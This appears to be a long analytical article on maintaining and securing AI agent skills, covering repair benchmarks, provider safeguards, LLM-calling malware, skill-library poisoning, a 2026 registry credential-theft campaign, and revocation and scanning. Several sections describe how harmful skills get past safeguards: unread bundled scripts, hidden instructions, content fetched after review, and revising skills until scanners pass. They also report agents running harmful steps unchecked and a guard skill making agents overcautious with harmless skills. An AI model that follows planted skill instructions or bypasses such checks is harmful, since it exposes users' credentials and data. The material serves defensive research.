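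*Repo2Skill-Evo* (Duan, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gave models all the code changes in a software release and asked them to update the skills written for the previous version. The benchmark contains 1,158 skills and covers 105 releases from 57 public projects. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each drafted a set of skills for every release, and an expert chose the better set and corrected it. The researchers then marked every line that the release had made wrong, a median of 92 lines per release. For instance, when the web framework Flask removed one setting, it invalidated table rows, written instructions and lines of a script in a single skill.

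Let G be the set of outdated lines and E the set of original lines that the model changed or deleted. Then

recall = |G ∩ E| / |G|, precision = |G ∩ E| / |E|, and F₁ = 2|G ∩ E| / (|G| + |E|).

Recall falls when a model leaves outdated lines in place, and precision falls when it changes lines that were still valid. F₁ combines the two. Each model attempted every release three times.

| Model | F₁ | Precision | Affected files the model examined |
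|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.7% | 75.7% | 95% |
| GLM-5.1 | 64.3% | 72.4% | 95% |
| GPT-5.4 | 58.8% | 55.7% | 93% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 47.0% | 71.6% | 74% |
| Doubao-Seed2-pro | 39.8% | 73.3% | 53% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 29.9% | 74.9% | 51% |

The models failed in different ways. GPT-5.4 had the highest recall, at 74.6%, but on average it changed nearly three times as many lines as were outdated. The two weakest models never examined about half of the affected files, and in 68.6% of runs MiniMax-M2.5 used up its 50 turns before finishing. When the researchers told the models which files to look at on 20 of the hardest releases, the average F₁ rose only from 32.8% to 45.0%, so the models still had trouble finding the right lines within a file.

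The benchmark contains only releases that had made some skill text wrong, so it cannot show how often this happens. A correct replacement does not raise F₁, and the researchers did not test whether the updated skills worked. Models newer than these six would probably score higher.

A repair can also damage parts of a skill that were still working. Yuan and colleagues give the example of a payment service that renames an argument and changes the unit in which it expects amounts. The repairer has to change the call, the conversion of amounts and any examples that use the old unit, while leaving unrelated payment rules alone. They define the success of an update as

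J = R × K × B × X,

where each factor is 1 or 0. R is 1 if the tasks that the change broke work again, K if the unaffected tasks still work, B if the agent obeys the new rules, and X if it produces the required outputs. A single failure makes the whole update a failure.

Yuan and colleagues have specified 385 tests on this plan and validated 19 conditions by running them. Their main results come from separate, simpler experiments that check whether the stored skill has the right contents and do not measure J. In these experiments, models maintained skills through four sequences of 16 steps, including 12 steps that restored an earlier version. When Qwen3.7-Plus wrote its edits in a general patch format, 44 of the 64 resulting states passed the first check. When the format also named the kind of change and limited the edit to the relevant part, 63 passed. For GLM-5.2, the number rose from 49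 to 55. Part of the gain came from fewer malformed patches, which fell from 11 to 1 for Qwen and from 10 to 4 for GLM.

Qwen did worse when it rewrote the entire skill at every step. Eight of the 64 states were wrong, all because of one mistake that entered at step 8 of one sequence and remained until step 15. The mistake also got into a saved version meant for undoing bad updates. A system that combined small edits with automatic checks and repairs got every state right and used 42,225 tokens instead of 958,833. However, each change notice specified the correct result so fully that a program could work out all 64 states without a model. A real repairer often has to decide what the skill should do now, which these experiments did not test.

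### Maintenance in public repositories

Many owners do little to maintain their skills. In *From Registry to Repository*, Gao, Baltes and colleagues (2026) collected skills from the public registry skills.sh and from individual projects on GitHub. Of 16,244 software-engineering skills in those projects, 58.8% changed at least once after being added. Developers had copied 2,462 of these skills from the registry, and 53% of the copies never changed afterwards. For 40.2% of those unchanged copies, the registry's version later changed, so the copies missed any corrections made there.

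Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *How Agent Skills Evolve*, traced 84,200 skills through 750,898 commits (recorded changes to a project's files). Of these skills, 58.5% changed fewer than five times after they were created. The true share is probably higher, because the study left out skills with three commits or fewer. Revisions came in bursts. 83.1% were made within a week of the previous one, and only 6.0% were made more than a month after it. These revisions look more like authors polishing new skills than owners keeping old ones up to date.

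Huang and colleagues used a language model to classify changes to 5,628 frequently revised skills. They found that 50.37% of the changes improved something that already worked, while about 18% brought a skill's knowledge, formats, interfaces, workflow or resources back into line with its surroundings. Developers revised workflows most often, in 40.0% of the changes, and steps for verifying results in only 4.7%.

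Gao and colleagues compared the first and last versions of 256 skills that projects had apparently written themselves. Developers had adapted 24.3% of them to a renamed item or a replacement tool. Maintainers added instructions about six times as often as they removed them, so old guidance tends to accumulate.

Little of this work is porting text from one agent to another. Gao and colleagues examined a sample of skills that developers had altered while copying them, and found porting, such as removing settings specific to Claude, in 12.2%. About three quarters of all copies were almost word for word, so porting affected only around 3% of copies. The 256 locally written skills contained no porting. Gao and colleagues nevertheless remark that maintaining a skill written for one agent largely involves porting it to other models such as Codex. Their counts do not support this for locally written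 skills, and they did not classify later edits to the copied ones.

Both studies end in spring 2026, about half a year after Anthropic launched skills. They can show how developers treat new skills, but not how well skills keep working over several years or model retirements.

### Repair after the author model is gone

While the model that wrote a skill is still in service, the skill's owner can ask it to make repairs. But a model does not normally remember earlier sessions, so unless someone has saved the original conversation, it has to work out the skill's purpose from the same files as any other reader. When the model is retired, the owner therefore loses no first-hand account of what the skill was for, but does lose a repairer that might have filled gaps in the text the way it did before.

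*Repo2Skill-Evo* offers some indirect evidence that a model can take over skills it did not draft. GLM-5.1 had drafted none of the skills, yet it scored higher than GPT-5.4, which had drafted a candidate set for every release. The comparison is confounded because the models differ in ability and an expert had corrected the drafts.

After the model is retired, a person or a successor model has to work out the author's intent from the files in the folder. For example, the office may have chosen its three-day limit because the bank resends failed transfers within three days. Code, tests, comments and prose preserve different parts of that intent.

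| Record | What it contains about the limit | What the repairer still has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Code | A difference of 3 days or less | Why the author chose three |
| Tests | 3 and 5 March count as a duplicate, 3 and 7 March do not | What should happen at a gap of exactly three days |
| Comment | "The bank resends failed transfers within three days" | Whether the bank still does |
| Prose | "Flag payments made close together" | How close is close enough |

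Suppose the bank starts resending transfers for up to five days. The program still runs and its tests still pass, but it misses the later duplicates. If a repairer raises the limit to five days, the second test fails, because 3 and 7 March are four days apart. A successor model that relies only on the tests might then reverse a correct repair. The comment gives the repairer a reason to change both the limit and the test, but only if somebody has noticed the change at the bank.

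Tests are still the best protection against accidental damage. In Xu and Wu's experiment, the original tests exposed 17 of the 20 rewrites that had followed outdated instructions. But tests help only if they run, and Sonnet's empty test runs show how easily a harness can record a check that never happened.

Many skills contain little besides prose for a repairer to work from. Huang and colleagues found scripts in 14.6% of skills and steps for verifying the result in 35.2%. Some maintainers do write down the reasons for their choices. Gao and colleagues mention a skill for streaming chat messages whose maintainer added a note headed "Why direct SDK?" to explain the choice of software library.

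It also helps to separate rules from descriptions, a distinction Xu and Wu recommend to model developers. "Run the tests before you commit" is a rule, and a repairer should keep it unless the owner changes their mind. A line naming the function a project uses for progress messages is a description, so a repairer can check it against the code and correct it. In the payments check, "never contact suppliers" is a rule, while "the supplier's name is in the payee column" is a description that the bank can make false at any time.

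The office can prepare for repairs while the model that wrote the skill is still available. It should save the conversation that produced the skill, if that still exists, and ask the model to explain each limit and exception. Without that conversation, the model may give a plausible reason that wasn't the real one, so someone who knows the bank and the suppliers should confirm each answer before adding it to the file.

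## Safeguards that act through the model

Maintenance keeps both harmful and useful skills working. The altered payments check also sends the office's supplier list to an outside address. The model's developer and the provider have several chances each month to stop that transfer if the check is a set of written steps, but none if it is a program on a timer.

### Five safeguards on the path to an effect

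An agent that follows the written steps on a hosted model sends the provider the skill's text, along with a key, which is a secret string that identifies the customer. The provider checks the key and the customer's account, and may run a classifier over the text before the model reads it. The model then chooses the next action and returns a tool call, which the provider may also classify. The harness can carry out the call and send the list only after that.

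Developers use refusal training to teach models to decline harmful requests. It takes effect when the model decides what to do, so a model might produce the list of duplicates but leave out the transfer, or stop and ask the office about it. The training is part of the weights and works wherever they run, but only if the model recognises the harm.

Skills make that harder because a skill consists of instructions that the agent is supposed to follow, so training models to be wary of instructions in tool output is little help. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu et al., 2026) traces the problem to the skill format, which has no boundary between instructions and data. Sending the list can therefore look to the model like another step in the office's procedure.

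The provider can update a classifier without retraining the model, so the classifier can protect even an old model against newly discovered kinds of harmful skills until the model is retired. But the text of a skill may not be enough to show whether it is harmful. For example, an outside address in the skill might belong to the office's accountant.

Usage monitoring can reveal patterns across a series of requests that no single request shows, but it often catches a problem only after some harm has occurred. A threat report from Anthropic (2025) describes an extortionist who had written preferred methods into the standing instruction file that Claude Code loads. Claude still made the tactical and strategic decisions, so the operation depended on Anthropic's service throughout, and Anthropic's safeguards could act on it. The extortionist nevertheless obtained health and financial records and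 sometimes demanded more than $500,000.

Banning an account or withdrawing a key blocks later requests. A ban shuts out a customer, and withdrawing a key disables one credential. Customers can withdraw their own leaked keys. Neither measure changes the skill file. Banning the person who published the altered payments check would not affect the offices that had installed it, because each office runs it on its own account.

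| Safeguard | Where it acts | Instructions on a hosted model | Instructions on the owner's open-weight copy | Code with no model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | In the model, as it chooses an action | Yes | Yes, as trained into that copy | No |
| Provider's classifier | On requests and answers | Yes | No | No |
| Usage monitoring | On records of many requests | Yes | No | No |
| Account ban | Before the provider accepts a request | Yes | No | No |
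| Key withdrawal | Before the provider accepts a request | Yes | No | No |

A model may still read a code skill when repairing it. If the bank renames a column and the office asks a successor model to fix the program, that model reads the code and might notice the transfer.

When an owner runs an open-weight model on their own machine, no provider receives the requests. Only the refusals trained into that copy remain, and the developer cannot improve them later. Anyone with the weights can also train the model further, which may weaken the refusals. If another company hosts the same open-weight model, that company can monitor requests and close accounts.

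### Malware that calls a language model

Some malicious programs query a language model while they run. These programs give some idea of how much a provider can achieve by cutting off access.

*LABScon25 Replay*, by Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro, describes a year-long search by SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne. A program that calls a commercial model usually has to contain an API key and some prompts, so the researchers searched for both in VirusTotal, a large collection of suspicious files. They found keys by matching text against the patterns that providers use, and they used small language-model classifiers to judge whether the prompts had a malicious purpose.

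The key search found more than 7,000 samples containing over 6,000 different keys. According to Paganini (2025), in *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer*, most of the samples were harmless files in which somebody had left a key by mistake, so these counts are a poor measure of how common such malware is. But the search also exposed a weakness in the malware. If the provider revokes a malicious program's only key, the program still has its prompts but can't send them to the model, and whatever it needed the model for stops working.

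One of the programs they found, MalTerminal, used GPT-4 to write either ransomware, which locks a victim's files for money, or code for controlling a machine remotely. It relied on an interface that OpenAI had deprecated in early November 2023, according to the researchers quoted by The Hacker News. They inferred that MalTerminal was written before then and is probably the earliest known malware of its kind. The date is likely but not certain, because programmers can keep using a deprecated interface. The researchers found no evidence that anyone had deployed MalTerminal.

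Retiring a model can disable malware as a side effect. A malicious program that names a retired model gets the same error as the office's payments check. If the provider redirects requests to a newer model, as Google has done, the program may keep running unless the newer model refuses its requests.

The LameHug malware shows why hosting matters. It sent its requests to an open-weight Qwen model on Hugging Face's hosted service, so Hugging Face could cut it off even though the model's developer, Alibaba, could not. Splunk's *From Prompt to Payload* cites CERT-UA, Ukraine's computer emergency team, as saying that attackers distributed LameHug in phishing emails, disguised as an image generator.

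PromptLock, by contrast, used OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss:20b through Ollama, software for running models locally. SonicWall explains that PromptLock carried written prompts instead of finished ransomware routines, and the model wrote the scripts during the attack. It therefore depended on a model as much as an instruction skill does, but it didn't use an OpenAI account that the company could close.

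More recent cases weaken the argument for relying on key withdrawal. Mascellino (2026), in *NIK C2 Malware Can Use Victims’ OpenAI Keys for AI Queries*, reports that the security group Cisco Talos found a program in use that can send stolen data to OpenAI for analysis. If its operator supplies no key, the program uses one already on the victim's computer. The victim then pays for the requests, and OpenAI's records identify the victim as the customer. Withdrawing that key stops the analysis, but also any legitimate skill that uses it.

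The program also has more than 52 commands, written as ordinary code, for tasks such as stealing passwords, recording keystrokes and capturing the screen. If OpenAI revoked every key the operator could use, the program could no longer analyze stolen data, but it could still steal more.

Theft of model access is common enough that Google has issued a warning about it. The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026) reports fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, and totals of $1 million at some organisations before anyone revoked the access. Revoking the access worked, but someone first had to notice the misuse. Intezer's *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference* links the demand for stolen, free and unguarded access to commercial providers detecting abuse and closing accounts.

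The fragility that SentinelLABS identified therefore mainly affects programs tied to one known key. An operator with accounts at several providers loses model access only when all of them cut it off, and an operator running an open-weight model locally need not depend on any provider.

### Scripts that never enter the model's context

Even on a hosted model, these safeguards can miss a harmful script in a mixed skill. According to Anthropic's documentation, only a bundled script's output has to enter the model's context. Claude can therefore follow harmless written steps and run a harmful script without having read it. If the output is an ordinary list of duplicate payments, nothing suspicious reaches the model or a provider's classifier.

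Claude can read a script before running it, but agents do not always do so. In *Skill-Inject*, Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) placed harmful steps either in the main text of a skill or in a separate script. When the harm depended on the circumstances, agents carried out 71.8% of the steps in scripts and 53.8% of those in text. When the steps were plainly harmful, the rates were 62.8% and 53.7%. Agents had often run the script without checking it.

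Reading the script may not be enough either. *From Productivity Boost to Ransomware Nightmare* (Cherny, 2025) describes a demonstration by the security company Cato Networks. Cherny's team took a skill that Anthropic had published for making animated images and added a small function that appeared to process the finished image. When the skill ran in a test environment, the function fetched outside code that installed an existing ransomware program, MedusaLocker, which encrypted the files there.

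Claude reviewed the code in the skill, as Axios' *Researchers trick Claude plug-in into deploying ransomware* (2025) notes, but it could not see what the function would download later. The user approved the skill once and received no further prompts. The ransomware was not in the skill's folder, so even a perfect reading of the folder would not have revealed it, though a cautious reader might have questioned why an image tool needed outside code.

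Anthropic replied that skills are designed to run code, that users see a warning first, and that users are responsible for running only skills they trust. Cherny agreed that skills are designed to run code but objected to how far a single approval extends. The warning lets users choose at the start, but it does not let them judge code that arrives afterwards.

This blind spot limits how much a skill's owner gains from a better successor model. The successor might flag a written instruction that its predecessor followed, yet it would run the same script and receive the same harmless output. Its better judgement helps only if it reads the script and the script contains enough information to assess.

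### Harmful procedures that stay in a library

An agent that saves its own skills may help with a harmful task once, save the method, and later use it to answer another user's innocent request. In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who asks for an automatic step in a software project to send private settings to an outside address, and wants it saved as the standard convention. Many tasks later, someone asks for the project's standard setup and the agent sends the settings again, although it handles the same request safely without the saved skill.

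The researchers built 25 sequences of 21 tasks. Each sequence alternated three blocks of harmful tasks with three blocks of related harmless ones, and ended with three harmless tasks in a new session. After every task, the researchers erased the conversation, the files and everything else except the skill library. Any harm that occurred in the final session only when the agent had a library must therefore have come from the saved skills.

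Researchers tested 21 combinations of four agents and six methods for writing skills from experience. All 21 wrote unsafe skills. In 19, the agent loaded an unsafe skill in a new session, and in 15 it caused harm there. The last figure was 14 according to an independent judge model. EvoSkill was the only method that caused harm at a consistently high rate on every agent, with harm in 25.3% to 30.7% of the final tasks.

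Two further tests suggest that the saved skills caused the harm. When the researchers replaced the harmful tasks with harmless ones, average harm in the new session fell from 13.1% to 1.5%. In a closer study of two combinations, harm was 35.3% after three harmful tasks and 41.3% after nine.

A refusal during the original task prevents a harmful action and can also keep the method out of the skill library. Once the method is in the library, a provider can ban the user who asked for it, but the next user will still get it. Monitoring won't find bad intent in the later request because the request contains no sign of it, so the model has to recognise the harm in the skill itself.

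Mao and colleagues' remedy, SafeEvolve, checks skills when the agent writes them and again when it uses them. A model looks for unsafe passages, which the system can delete or narrow but not rewrite. The system then favours skills that have been useful and carry little risk when retrieving them, and drops those linked to harm. In tests on one agent with two skill-writing methods, harm in the new session fell from 21.3% to 4.0%, but the share of tasks completed also fell, from 53.3% to 40.7%. A version that checked whether repaired skills still worked completed 52.0% of tasks, with harm at 5.3%.

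Every agent in the study used MiniMax-M2.7, which also wrote the skills, so the results cannot show what a successor would do with the library. A successor might refuse to use the harmful methods, but it might also load skills that MiniMax-M2.7 ignored. For example, one skill-writing method produced broad, unsafe skills that the agent never retrieved, but a different model could retrieve and use them.

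A skill library can become harmful without any harmful request. *SkillHarm* (Ning, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested skills, written in the style of published ones, that seemed to work normally in one session but altered their own stored files, causing harm the next time an agent used them. The most vulnerable system carried out the harm in 69.3% of cases. Explicit refusals were even rarer than with skills that caused harm immediately, because nothing looked wrong during the first session.

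### Testing old skills on newer models

If newer models refuse unsafe skills that older ones followed, then after a model is retired, its instruction skills are interpreted by a more careful model. No published study appears to have tested a retired model's official replacement on the unsafe skills that the retired model had followed. The closest evidence is from *OpenSkillRisk* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026), which gave the same 263 risky skills to older and newer models.

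The skills came from public marketplaces. Of these, 139 were malicious in any circumstances, and 124 could be safe if the user had authorised the action. Each skill was paired with an ordinary task, a set of files and simulated outside services. The agents received an instruction to put the user's goal ahead of the skill's directions and to remember that the user might not know about hidden risks. Agents without that instruction might do worse.

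The following comparisons keep the harness the same, with the counts calculated from the published percentages.

| Harness | Older model | Unsafe runs | Newer model | Unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 139 of 263 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70 of 263 |
| Codex | GPT-5.3 Codex | 62 of 263 | GPT-5.4 | 51 of 263 |
| Claude Code | DeepSeek V3.2 | 79 of 263 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 85 of 263 |

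The Gemini figures imply that the newer model avoided at least 69 unsafe actions that the older one had taken. The avoidance was mostly deliberate. The share of runs in which the agent warned the user and blocked the risk rose from 15.6% to 64.6%, and it nearly always completed the user's task by a safer route. But in another 8.0% of runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro reported the risk and either went ahead anyway or warned the user too late.

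DeepSeek's newer model did slightly worse than its predecessor, although the difference of six skills could be due to chance. Even the safest combination, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, acted unsafely with 45 of the 263 skills. Newer models can have better safeguards, but they don't always.

Schmotz and colleagues found large differences between models of the same generation. When skills contained plainly harmful instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 followed them in 8.5% of runs, the larger Claude Opus 4.5 in 15.9%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 46.3%. An owner who switched from Haiku to Sonnet to get better work would have got a model much more likely to follow such instructions.

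In such tests, models sometimes appear cautious only because they never open the harmful file. Ning and colleagues found that this accounted for many of the failed attacks, and that attacks succeeded much more often among agents that did open it. A more thorough successor might read reference files that its predecessor skipped, and so encounter harmful instructions for the first time.

Late-2026 models are still vulnerable. *One Skill, Two Masters* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, the recommended replacement for GPT-4o, carried out harmful skill content in most tests on one benchmark. The paper used different attacks from the earlier benchmarks, so its results do not show that these models are worse than the ones they replace.

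Evidence that doesn't involve skills is also mixed. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that updated GPT and Claude models refused substantially less often than their predecessors, while a newer Qwen model refused more often. An owner therefore can't assume that a successor will refuse everything its predecessor refused. Fewer refusals don't necessarily mean more harm, though, because a newer model can give a safe answer where the older one refused.

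One partial remedy is to write safety checks into a file as well. Liu and colleagues wrote a guard skill that tells an agent what to check before using other skills. It helped only a little when agents could choose whether to load it. When the researchers loaded it first, unsafe actions fell from 20.5% to 7.2% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 32.3% to 14.5% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. But agents were then overcautious with 22.5% of harmless skills on average.

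The researchers based the guard on the attack categories in their own benchmark, which probably made it look more effective than it would be elsewhere. An owner can still keep such a file when a model retires and load it for the successor. But because it is an instruction skill, it can't protect anything that runs without a model.

### Do instruction skills become safer as models improve?

There is an argument that instruction skills should become safer as providers replace old models. The text of a harmful instruction skill is fixed, but each new model that interprets it may refuse to follow it, whereas a harmful program runs as it always did. Nobody would need to find and correct every copy, which would be a considerable advantage because developers leave so many copied skills unchanged.

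For this to work, users have to move to the newer model. Retirement forces them off the old one, at least on the provider's own service, and a redirect moves them automatically. Developers mostly stay with the same provider after a retirement, so most ordinary users probably do end up on a newer model from the same company. But the two models may be available side by side for months. If a share wᵢ of users runs model i, and that model acts unsafely in a fraction uᵢ of cases, the overall rate is

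R = Σ wᵢuᵢ.

Based on the benchmark figures, the rate would be about 40% with half the users on Gemini 2.5 Pro and half on Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 27% once everyone had moved to Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The newer model also has to recognise the harm, and greater ability alone may not be enough. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the average rate of unsafe action was 22.0% for skills that were always malicious and 35.6% for those whose safety depended on the user's permission. Even a very capable model cannot determine whether the office has authorised the outside address if nobody has recorded it. Schmotz and colleagues conclude that larger models will not solve the problem, and that agents need explicit information about what they are allowed to do.

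Greater ability can even increase the harm. Let c be the chance that a model could carry out a harmful procedure and r the chance that it refuses when it could. The chance of harm is then

h = c(1 − r).

Suppose the old model has c = 0.5 and r = 0.4, so h is 0.30. If the successor raises c to 0.9, r must rise above 0.67 for the skill to become safer. These numbers are illustrative, but a clumsy harmful skill that often failed on an old model could well succeed on a stronger one unless the model becomes more careful at least as quickly as it becomes more capable.

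The argument is weakest when the user wants the harm. *HarmfulSkillBench*, by Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, studies public skills meant for purposes such as fraud and cyberattacks. Someone who uses one of these skills can look for the most permissive model available, so the average across users no longer matters. The skill stays dangerous as long as at least one model will follow it and can carry it out.

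An old open-weight model can meet both conditions indefinitely. It does not have to match the newest hosted models, because a detailed skill makes up for some of the competence a weaker model lacks. This lets an honest owner replace an expensive model with a small local one, but it also lets a malicious user avoid a provider's safeguards.

The claim therefore holds best when the user doesn't know the skill is harmful, the model is hosted, and the harm is recognisable from the skill's text. An office that installed the altered payments check as written steps would meet these conditions if one of the steps was to send the supplier list to a stranger. Moving to a more careful model could protect the office even if nobody there ever discovered the added step. If a bundled script made the transfer instead, the same upgrade might change nothing.

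## Removing, revoking and correcting copies of a skill

File-side safeguards act on the stored skill, so they work the same way whichever model is in service. But someone has to apply them to every copy. A popular skill can have thousands of copies, and an agent that has used it may have left parts of it in places where nobody would think to look.

Suppose the office downloaded its altered payments check from a public registry, a site that lists skills for installation. The skill, or enough of it to cause trouble, could then be in six places.

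| Place | How the skill gets there | Who can act | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry listing | The publisher submits it | The registry's operator | Take down the listing |
| Source repository | The publisher uploads the files | The hosting company | Remove the repository |
| Mirror or fork | Another site or user copies the files | Whoever runs that copy | Remove or correct it separately |
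| Installed copy | The office downloads it | The office | Delete or update the folder and cancel any scheduled run |
| Memory entry | The agent makes a note of the procedure | The office | Find and delete the note |
| Transcript | The harness saves the conversation | The office, and the provider if it keeps a copy | Delete it or keep it away from the agent |

Taking down the listing prevents new installations from that page but doesn't affect the other five places. Removing the source repository can even hinder a repair, because an update command then has nowhere to fetch a corrected version from.

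The code and written versions of the check both spread through the first four places as files. They differ more in the last two, because a model that has followed the written steps may have saved a summary of them in its own words. A program that runs on a timer is summarized this way only if a model has read or repaired it.

### The skills.sh campaign

In July 2026 an attacker used skills.sh, a registry run by the cloud company Vercel, to distribute skills that stole passwords and keys. *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*, by the Zenity Labs researchers who reported the attack, describes what happened and when.

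On 2 July the attacker registered a web address resembling that of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and copied Paperclip's source code, including the useful skills that come with it, into a look-alike organisation on GitHub. By 5 July skills.sh was listing the copied skills, and one already showed 2,264 installations. At that point the skill files were identical to the originals, so a reviewer would have found nothing wrong with them.

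On 11 July the attacker added the same setup document to the skills in seven places. The document instructed agents to download and run a program that searched the computer for credentials and sent them to the attacker. The main skill files still described legitimate tasks, and an agent opened the setup document only when it needed to install or start Paperclip. That day the skills were eighth on the registry's trending list, and six of them had a combined 46,600 installations.

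By 2 August the counters for the whole family added up to more than 1.7 million installations. The number of victims is unknown and probably much smaller, because Vercel counts installations rather than people, many of the skills referred to one another, and some installations date from before 11 July. However, a user who installed a clean copy in the first week could have replaced it with the malicious version by later running an update command.

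Zenity Labs noticed the skills late on 1 August. Vercel and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, removed the listings and repositories within 12 hours of being told. The malicious text had been public for about three weeks, so nearly all of the delay came before anyone reported it.

The takedown did not remove copies people had already made. Zenity Labs warned that the instructions might remain in other repositories, on sites that collect skills, and on users' machines. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* notes that people who had installed the skills had to remove them by hand. Anyone whose agent had run the program also had to replace every password and key the program could have read, because deleting the folder does not undo a theft.

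Malicious skills have also returned or stayed up on ClawHub, a registry for the OpenClaw agent. One malicious listing disappeared on 3 February 2026, but the security company Snyk soon found a renamed variant with nearly 100 installations. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) found malicious payloads in 76 of the 3,984 skills it examined. At least eight of those 76 were still available when the report came out.

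### Why copies receive no signal

An installed skill has no built-in connection to its publisher. The specification has no field for an address where a harness could check whether the publisher or a registry has withdrawn the skill. Li and colleagues write that users typically approve a skill once and continue to trust it afterward, and that the major community marketplaces don't require a security review before publication.

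ChatGPT plugins, an earlier way of extending a model, were easier to withdraw than skills stored as local files. A plugin ran on its developer's servers, and OpenAI reviewed it before listing it. When OpenAI shut down the plugin system on 9 April 2024, every plugin stopped working in ChatGPT, and users had no leftover programs to delete. Skills keep working after a company loses interest in them, which is much of their appeal, but this also allows harmful skills to stay in use.

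Three additions to the format could help. The simplest is signing. The publisher uses a secret key to calculate a signature from the files, and the harness checks it with a matching public key. This would expose a mirror that had altered the payments check. It would not have stopped the July attacker, who could have signed the malicious files with their own key. But investigators could then have revoked everything signed with that key by revoking the key itself.

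Version-bound trust ties an approval to the exact contents of a skill, usually through a hash, a short value that is calculated from a file and changes if anyone edits the file. Under this system, the new setup document of 11 July would have required a new approval. In *We pinned every AI skill we run to a hash*, Alfred and Bob (2026) describe how a small firm does this for 60 skills, plugins and local tool packages. A daily scan compares every file with its recorded hash. It caught all ten changes they planted as a test, including one line added to a skill's instructions, which their existing scan had missed.

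Some software is designed for broader approval. According to its documentation, the JavaScript package manager pnpm links a dependency's skills to an agent only after the user approves them, but that approval covers every skill in every later version of the package. A later version can therefore deliver a correction or a malicious change without further work by the user.

Pinning a version has the opposite drawback because it also holds back corrections. Many copied skills already miss changes made in the registry. Alfred and Bob wait 14 days before trusting a changed skill again, unless they record a reason for an exception. The wait gives other people time to find a problem, but two weeks would not always be enough. For a change made on 11 July, the wait would have ended on 25 July, a week before Zenity Labs noticed the campaign.

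Signing and pinning alone don't alert an owner when an approved version turns out to be harmful. Owners also need a revocation channel, such as a list of withdrawn hashes, names and keys that the harness downloads regularly and checks before it loads a skill.

Parts of such a channel exist. *vlt 1.5.0 Adds Agent Skills Management* (Gooding, 2026) describes a package manager that records skill versions in a lockfile and uses a security company's data to filter out packages known to be malicious. pnpm removes its link to a skill if the user revokes approval or the package no longer includes it. VirusTotal (2026) offers a plugin for two agents that can block files whose exact hashes VirusTotal has already flagged. Each protects only the people who use that software.

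A general channel would need a rule for when the harness cannot reach the list. If the harness refuses to load any skill, a network fault could stop the office's monthly check. If it carries on, as VirusTotal's plugin does by default, an attacker who can block the connection can keep a revoked skill in use. The list's operator could also disable legitimate skills by mistake or under pressure, which is a reason to give publishers a way to appeal.

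A check in the harness would work better for instruction skills than for code skills. The harness has to load written steps before a model can follow them, so it can consult the list every time. But the office's scheduler starts the payments program without going through a harness. To stop that program, the check would have to run in the scheduler, the language runtime or the operating system, where antivirus software already runs similar checks.

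### Recognising code and prose

A copy has to be recognised before it can be removed, and exact matching is the most dependable way to recognise unchanged copies. The setup document in the July campaign was identical in all seven places, so a single hash would find every one. Zenity Labs published hashes of the malicious skill archives for this purpose. Exact matching works equally well for code and prose, but it fails if someone rewrites a line or rewords a sentence.

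To find altered copies, a scanner has to look for suspicious content or behaviour. However its code is written, a program that sends the supplier list to a stranger must open a connection, and an analyst can run it in isolation and watch for that. Written instructions can describe the same transfer in many different ways. Their effect also depends on the model that reads them, so testing an instruction skill with one model does not guarantee that a successor will respond to it in the same way.

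Much of the harm in public skills comes from their written instructions. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) covers 35,878 skills that users had submitted to the company. VirusTotal classified 6,637 of them as malicious, and 62% of those contained no malicious code. A scanner that looked only for malicious code would have missed about 4,100 of these skills. People submit files to VirusTotal for many reasons, including suspicion, so the figures do not show what share of all public skills is malicious.

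Careful reading would expose most of these skills. VirusTotal found that only 90 of the 6,637 (1.4%) hid the harmful instruction so that the agent would see it but a person viewing the page in a browser or editor probably would not. In the rest, a reviewer could see the harmful step, though its author might have made it look routine. The 1.4% is a lower bound because VirusTotal counted only the hiding places it could confirm.

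Registries have started to scan skills automatically. Socket, the security company whose data vlt uses, reports that OpenClaw began sending every skill on ClawHub to VirusTotal in February 2026. ClawHub blocks downloads of skills that VirusTotal flags as malicious and puts warnings on suspicious ones. OpenClaw acknowledged that the scans would miss some skills, especially those that rely only on natural language. *ClawHub Security Signals*, by Koc, Erichsen and colleagues, has since provided a dataset of 67,453 skill versions with results from three kinds of scanner. The paper treats detecting malicious skills as a different problem from detecting ordinary malicious packages.

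An attacker can also test a skill against the scanners before publishing it and keep revising it until it passes, while a registry usually examines each package as submitted. The Hacker News (2026) describes how the security company Trail of Bits got skills past ClawHub's detector, a scanner from Cisco and all three scanners used by skills.sh.

The July campaign gives a rough comparison of how quickly people find malicious code and malicious prose. The attacker also published two packages with credential-stealing code on PyPI, the main public collection of Python software. Researchers spotted the first in under two hours and the second within an hour, while the setup document stayed on skills.sh for about three weeks.

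The form of the attack may not account for the whole difference, because security companies have watched PyPI for years and skill registries are new. Researchers found the packages quickly, but the exposure continued. PyPI recorded downloads of both until 26 July, 13 days after researchers had identified the first.

### Content that arrives after the review

Even a perfect scan covers only what exists when it runs. If a skill refers to an outside page, a review can cover the skill's own files and, at best, what the page contains at the time. An agent that uses the skill later follows those files and whatever the page contains by then. If the page's owner has replaced everything on it, the hash of the skill's own files still matches.

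The security firm AIR demonstrated this in June 2026 with a skill for building web pages. As The Hacker News explains, the skill contained instructions for agents to install a design tool by following the documentation at a web address AIR controlled. At first, the address led to the tool's real documentation. Every scanner AIR tried marked the skill as safe, and the maintainers of a skill collection with about 36,000 stars on GitHub accepted it after a few days. AIR also advertised the skill on Instagram to people in marketing, sales and design.

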